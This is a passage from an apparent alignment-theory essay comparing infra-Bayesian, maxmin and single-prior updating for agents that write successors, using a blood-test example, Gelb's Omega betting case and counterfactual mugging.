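$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part keeps the probability that $\mu$ gave to histories that fit the observation, without scaling it back up to one. A distribution that gave the observation a low probability therefore has less influence on the comparison. The second part adds the return the agent expected from the histories it can now rule out. A final step rescales all the scores in the same way, which leaves their order unchanged.

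In the blood-test problem, the scores are losses, so the agent looks for the lowest maximum. Suppose a patient's result is 0, and the plan would have predicted a response after a result of 1. Two distributions are enough to show what happens, one where the result always matches the response and one where it never does. In each sum below, the first number is the loss from patients with a result of 0, and the second is the offset for patients with a result of 1.

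| Choice after a result of 0 | Result always matches | Result never matches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a response | 1/3 + 0 | 0 + 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Toss a coin | 1/6 + 0 | 1/3 + 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Predict no response | 0 + 0 | 2/3 + 1/3 | 1 |

The agent predicts a response, as it had planned. Prior-by-prior updating would drop the offsets and divide each first number by the probability of the result. The three worst cases would then be 1, 1/2 and 1, so the agent would toss a coin.

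The agent stays consistent because each sum is the loss of a complete policy, as the agent would have calculated it before the test. With a single distribution, the offset is the same for every choice and drops out, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Adding offsets would also keep an agent consistent if it ranked policies by their best case, so this consistency is no reason to prefer the worst case. Aryal and colleagues justify the worst case on the grounds that it guarantees a lower bound on expected return. As with the inspector's contract, that is an ordinary reason only for someone who has a use for the guarantee.

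Infra-Bayesian agents also avoid one of Soares's objections, that a maxmin agent must play defensively forever, even if its environment turns out to be benign. Aryal and colleagues let the agent assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is a set of distributions. The agent averages across hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one, so it can learn that a hypothesis with a milder worst case fits better. A hypothesis under which every policy ends in the same disaster adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

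In a test with unknown odds, their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. The test shows that the method can work as its designers intended. It covers only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which are much simpler than the ones a self-modifying agent would face.

### Is a single prior unsafe for a successor?

Infra-Bayesians have a further argument against handing down a single prior. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, imagines an agent called Omega that asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely for each question. A correct bet wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1, so he expects to gain 0.05 by betting. But Omega can predict the answers and Bob's bets, and whenever he would get at least one question wrong, it asks him one of those. This happens three times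 in four, so Bob loses an average of 0.475 a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian who allows for every way Omega might choose the question, refuses to bet.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, although Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds. Bob's mistake is to assume that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to his bets. A Bayesian who put the chance of such selection above about 10% would refuse too. Gelb replies that this requires Bob to believe in an odd causal structure, but that belief is no odder than the guard's belief that an opponent studies his habits.

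Gelb's argument about self-modification is stronger. An agent that rewrites itself needs a model of itself, and the model can't be perfect because an agent can't contain a hypothesis more complex than it is. The true situation therefore lies outside its hypotheses, and a single-prior successor may become confident of something false. This is misspecification again, and it gives the agent a good reason to doubt any prior it writes. But it doesn't show that guarding against the worst member of some set would work better, because the true situation may lie outside that set too.

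### What the agent would drop and what it may keep

A maxmin agent has reason, by its own standard, to stop re-solving its problem on updated sets, because re-solving can only match or worsen the guarantee it had in advance. It may still rank whole policies by their worst case. Ranking them this way gives the agent no reason to stop doing so, and when the urns are separate, the agent has a reason to pass the ranking on to its successor. How much of this the agent can do depends on what it foresees and how far it trusts its successor.

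Foresight matters because the offsets in the infra-Bayesian update depend on what the agent would have done, and gained, in situations that never arose, so following the update sometimes means accepting a loss. *Counterfactual mugging*, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers, is an extreme case. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads it asks the agent for 100, and after tails it pays the agent 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying gains 4,950 on average, so an agent that writes its successor before the toss will design it to pay. After heads, the successor hands over 100 and gets nothing back. An agent with a single prior has the same reason to bind its successor, so the case for keeping to plans doesn't depend on ambiguity.

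A plan can also leave out something important, such as a later study of how the blood test relates to the response. The agent should let its successor make a new plan after such a discovery, but not after seeing evidence that the original plan already covered. Otherwise, the successor could treat every test result as a discovery and go back to tossing coins.

Demski's *Understanding Trust* treats self-modification as a question of trust between "agent-moments", which needn't belong to the same agent. In the blood-test problem, the value of a rewrite depends on how far the agent can trust its successor. Let $t$ be the probability that the successor keeps to the plan, and suppose that it otherwise re-solves the problem. Building the successor then reduces the expected loss by $t/6$ per patient. If the rewrite itself adds 0.10 per patient to the loss, it is worthwhile only when $t$ exceeds 0.6.

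An agent with an imperfect model of itself may know only that $t$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. At the midpoint, 0.7, the rewrite would save about 0.117, enough to justify making it. A maxmin agent considers only the saving at 0.5, about 0.083, which is too small, so it doesn't rewrite itself. Its aversion to ambiguity about its successor therefore stops it from removing the reversals that ambiguity aversion causes.
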